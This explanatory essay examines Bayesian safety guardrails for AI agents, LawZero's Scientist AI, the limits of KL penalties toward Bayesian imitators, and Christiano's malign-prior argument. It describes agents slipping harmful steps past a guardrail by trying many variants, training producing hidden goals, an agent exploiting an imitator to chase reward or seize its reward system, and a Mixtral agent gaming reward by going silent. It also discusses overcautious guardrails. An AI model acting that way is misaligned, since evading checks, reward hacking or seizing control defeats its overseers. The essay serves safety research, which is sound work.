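In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee. Each member has a theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. It is safer to go by the most alarmed member whose theory is still plausible.

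The method ranks theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

Suppose there are four theories, each with a prior weight of 1/4, and α is 0.01.

| Theory | Weight after the data | Share of running total | Kept? | Probability that the action causes harm |
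|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 1 | Yes | 0.001 |
| B | 0.080 | 0.082 | Yes | 0.02 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.015 | Yes | 0.40 |
| D | 0.005 | 0.005 | No | 0.90 |

The weighted average of the four probabilities is about 1.3%, so a guardrail that used the average and blocked anything above 5% would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses theory C's 40% and blocks it.

The theorem states that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the chance of harm, for any action at any time. With δ at 5%, the limit in the example is 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125, so an α of 0.01 is small enough. The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's weight, which starts at 4. Its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 80 is at most 4/80, or 5%. If it never reaches 80, the true theory's weight stays above 1/80,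 which is more than α, so the guardrail always keeps the true theory.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with positive prior weight and that the posterior weights are exact. It doesn't require independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. A simpler bound for independent observations needs no α, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

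This protection makes the guardrail too cautious. If the true theory has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail may then keep a theory that agrees with the true one about everything so far but predicts disaster after the proposed action, even if that theory has only a trillionth of the true one's weight. A list as long as Solomonoff's would contain such a theory for almost every action. Bengio and his coauthors list controlling overcaution as an open problem.

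They tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average rewards, so there are only 1,024 theories. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often died. Across all actions, the guardrail overestimated the danger more often than the theorem requires, but this was because of the safer actions. When α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

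### What the network would have to get right

Bengio and colleagues plan to train a network to estimate the posterior weights, and perhaps also to find the cautious theory. They list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem.

The guarantee can still hold despite some kinds of error. Suppose the network's weights add up to at most 1, and its weight for the true theory is never less than half the exact weight. In the example, the true theory's weight then stays above 0.00625, so we can restore the guarantee by lowering α to 0.006. An absolute error of 0.01 is far more dangerous, because it could reduce the weight from 0.0125 to 0.0025 and remove the true theory from the set. So on every history that the agent can bring about, the network must not underestimate the true theory's weight by more than a known factor, or miss the most alarming theory among those it should keep.

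A low average error doesn't ensure that safety guarantees carry over to a trained network. Li and Teng showed that a predictor can be very close to a Bayesian mixture on average and still fail badly in a rare environment. Suppose a guardrail estimates the probability of harm for a million proposed actions and is right about all but one, which it gives a 0.1% chance of causing harm when the true chance is 90%. Its mean squared error is less than one in a million, but an agent that has learned which plans get approved may propose exactly that action. Bengio and his coauthors raise this worry and do not claim to have solved it.

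### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 plan by Bengio and others, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict the world without having goals. The plan suggests keeping the system free of goals by, for example, fixing a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI.

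The design centres on a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for its safety. The Predictor's training data would separate facts from claims. If a claim that a drug is harmless appears on a web page, the data record only that the claim appeared there on a certain date. The network has to infer separately the probability that the drug is harmless. Training would never reward the network for what happens after people act on its answers, so it would have no incentive to use its answers to change the world.

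The argument for accuracy assumes that, with more computation, the network converges to the exact posterior on the queries it will receive in use. It follows almost directly from this assumption that overconfident answers become rare. For example, an answer might count as overconfident if the network gives a probability below 0.05 when the posterior gives one above 0.1. Every such answer is off by more than 0.05, so if errors that large become rare, overconfident answers do too.

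"Rare" here means rare in the distribution of queries. The paper acknowledges that after any finite amount of training, the network may be overconfident on unusual queries. If it makes such a mistake on one query in a million, a guardrail that handles ten million queries a day will make about ten of these mistakes daily. The guarantee would cover the dangerous cases only if the error were small on each safety-critical query, or if those queries were common enough for the average error to reflect them.

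### Would training produce a hidden goal?

The paper's argument for safety is separate, and it doesn't require the network to match the posterior closely. It concerns the chance that training happens to produce a Predictor that would cause serious harm even with a guardrail in place. We group all possible Predictors by their training loss. The bound on this chance is the product of two numbers:

- the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, when we pick Predictors at random as we would before training
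- the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction

For example, if the fraction were one in a trillion and the factor were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. The paper argues that the fraction and the factor are both small, but doesn't measure them in a trained network.

The argument for a small fraction is that serious harm would require many consistent false reassurances, which few Predictors would produce by accident. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that Predictors with goals are an exponentially small fraction of all Predictors. Accurate Predictors are exponentially rare too, yet training finds them because the loss guides it there. So the case depends on the second number, and on the claim that nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors. This is a good reason to doubt that a harmful goal would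 appear by chance, but the argument is weaker if some feature that lowers the loss also tends to produce goals. The authors accept that possibility and try to bound it.

The coordination could also come from outside the Predictor. Suppose an agent's plan has ten harmful steps, and the guardrail catches each with 99.9% probability, with independent errors across steps and variants of them. The chance that all ten steps pass on the first attempt is 10⁻³⁰. But if the agent can try 10,000 variants of each step, the chance that it gets all ten through is over 99.9%. This can happen even if the Predictor has no hidden goal and makes only ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their argument, along with ordinary errors due to limited data or computing power.

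They respond to worries about approximation by arguing that errors alone don't give the network an incentive to steer events. They also recommend wide safety margins and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. The first point seems right about hidden goals but doesn't help with ordinary errors. The second helps only if the network is uncertain in the cases where it is wrong. Judging risk by the most alarming plausible theory, as the 2024 guardrail does, would add some protection. The Predictor is instead meant to give the posterior average, which was 1.3% in the earlier table.

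A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that the plan separates agents from predictors too sharply, because a network that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its top-rated output a "move". The 2026 paper accepts that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent, and claims only that the Predictor won't have goals of its own. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but the safety of the whole system then needs other arguments. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and recommends adding partly independent checks around it.

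### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Most of this design had not yet been built in late 2026. The safety case states requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the case in July, said it rested on assumptions and proposed experiments to test them. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal was a guardrail to attach to other companies' models.

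LawZero's research page in November 2026 included one experimental study. The researchers disturbed language models' internal activity at one sentence of a text, and models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence. The work may help researchers study whether models can detect that they are in training, but it doesn't test how closely a network matches a posterior. The page listed no results from a trained Predictor.

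### When imitating a trusted person is not safe

Besides the problem discussed so far, that a network may fall short of exact Bayesian reasoning, such reasoning is itself unsafe in some uses.

Developers often train a language model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it earn rewards. Because the rewards never capture exactly what the developers want, the developers also limit how far the model's behaviour can move from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Staying close to an imitator of people is meant to keep the agent from doing anything that people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this safeguard can fail when the imitator is a good Bayesian.

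Suppose trusted operators have had 1,000 chances to switch off an alarm and have never done it. An imitator that uses Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/1,002 to their switching it off next time. It predicts the operators well, with an expected loss of only about 0.0014 bits on their next decision. But an agent that is certain to switch off the alarm has a divergence of only about 10 bits from the imitator, even though its divergence from the operators is infinite. After a million observations, its divergence from the imitator is still only about 20 bits. Training gives the imitator a low loss on what the operators do, but safety requires a high loss on actions they would never take.

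An agent can start such behaviour and continue it while diverging little from Solomonoff's mixture. We choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the arrival of the year 2050. For every hypothesis about the operators, there is another that makes identical predictions until that event, then predicts that they will pursue the agent's reward. If the change takes Δ extra bits to describe, these hypotheses together hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the mixture's weight, and no data from before the event can reduce that share. By dominance, an agent that switches to seeking reward after the event has a total divergence from the mixture of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. If Δ is 50 and the agent takes a million more actions, the average is at most about 0.00005 bits per action.

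More data hardly helps, because although it rules out events that have already happened, there is always some simplest event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem shows only that the agent can get close to the maximum reward, which is dangerous when the highest rewards require something harmful, such as taking control of the system that issues them.

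The researchers also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base model, with a fixed limit on the agent's total divergence from it. With a limit of about 29 bits, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of the permitted divergence at the start, after which further silence added almost none. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the base model's teaching better in 89% of cases.

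With a limit of about 14 bits, the agent moved less completely towards silence. That limit still lets the agent routinely do something the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and his coauthors doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit an imitator's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

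Their remedy uses the same set of plausible theories as the guardrail. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any theory in the set gives it, rather than the average, and uses the remaining probability as its chance of asking a person for help. If three plausible theories give switching off the alarm probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. As long as the true theory is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the operators would, so any agent within b bits of the imitator is within b bits of the operators. The imitator also asks for help less and less often, because the cubes of its chances of asking have a finite sum.

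This guarantee is just as sensitive to approximation. If a network gives an action a probability of 0.0001 where the exact method gives 0, the divergence of an agent that takes that action drops from infinite to about 13 bits. The error is tiny by almost any average measure, but the guarantee holds only if the network's probability never exceeds the operators' by more than a known factor. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Cohen and his coauthors suggest that several separately trained networks might stand in for the set of theories. Where a catastrophe is possible, though, they are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.

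### Agents inside the universal prior

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may give a lot of weight to hypotheses that contain agents with aims of their own. Suppose we use Solomonoff induction to predict the data from a camera. A direct hypothesis describes the laws of physics and the camera's location in the universe. A rival hypothesis describes another simple universe and a place in it to read bits from. If intelligent beings evolve there, they might work out that someone elsewhere relies on the universal prior, and arrange for those bits to match the camera's data. They could predict correctly until an important decision, then give a false prediction that serves their aims.

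The rival might have the shorter program. Suppose the laws of either universe take 500 bits to describe and locating the camera takes another 300, so the direct hypothesis takes 800. The beings can choose a place that is easy to describe, which takes perhaps 100 bits instead of 300. Dividing their efforts among 2⁵⁰ sequences worth influencing adds another 50, so the rival takes 650. It would then start with 2¹⁵⁰ times as much weight as the direct hypothesis. These numbers are invented, and if the beings had to cover 2²⁵⁰ sequences, the direct hypothesis would be shorter by 50 bits. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real figures.

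One objection is that the beings would have to reproduce our data exactly, which might take more computing power than their universe contains. Another is that they have no reason to try, because no one can compute the universal prior and so no one's decisions depend on it. A defender could answer that good approximations might give the beings a similar opportunity, or that a standard with this flaw is a poor one to approximate.

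The regret bound also limits the number of errors. If only the two hypotheses in the first example remain, the direct one is 150 bits behind, so the mixture can favour the wrong bit at most about 150 times. This limit is reassuring for a forecaster with a million predictions to make, but less so for an agent like AIXI, which may face a choice it can't undo.

### Does approximation remove these problems?

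Limits on running time would exclude the beings in Christiano's argument. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on random programs that ran for at most 1,000 steps, far too few to simulate a civilisation. The same limit also rules out simulating physics directly, so the predictor has to rely on rougher models of the world.

A trained network could still contain something that pursues a goal, even though no other universe is involved. The Scientist AI safety case argues that even if the posterior explains the data through a "hidden strategic actor", sustained harm would still require a rare pattern of errors. This argument doesn't cover a prior that someone has deliberately engineered to cause harm. So approximation seems to remove the original form of Christiano's problem, but it leaves the more ordinary worry that training might produce a network with hidden aims.

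The problem with imitators is harder to avoid. A time limit could exclude the theorem's hypotheses, which search through every possible policy for one with a high reward, but it would not exclude simple, fast behaviour such as staying silent. A cruder imitator might also give harmful actions more probability than an exact imitator would, making it even easier for an agent to exploit.

### Do ideal theories tell us anything about real systems?

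A sceptic can accept these theorems and still think they are a poor guide to neural networks. Nobody runs Solomonoff induction, and the unknown constants in its bounds may be larger than any quantity we care about. The tests with exchangeable data showed that language models break rules that exact Bayesians obey. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, reports that critics doubt Scientist AI would be as technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

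Cohen and colleagues concede that their theorem concerns an unrealistic algorithm, but argue that Solomonoff induction is a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so we should be wary of its failures appearing in real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They did not take this for granted, so they tested Mixtral.

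This reply is more convincing for warnings than for guarantees. A theorem about an ideal imitator shows that predicting trusted people well isn't enough to make an imitator a safe standard, whether or not anyone can build the ideal one, though it doesn't establish that a particular network will fail.

A safety guarantee carries over to a trained network only if every property used in the proof also holds for the network. The sceptic is right that work on the Bayesian oracle and Scientist AI has not yet shown this. Researchers could test part of this without an exact posterior to compare with. They could build a simulated world in which they know the true chance of harm, train an agent to get harmful actions past the guardrail, and count how often it succeeds. A low count would be better evidence that the guardrail works than a low average loss, but only for agents that search no harder than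 the one tested.
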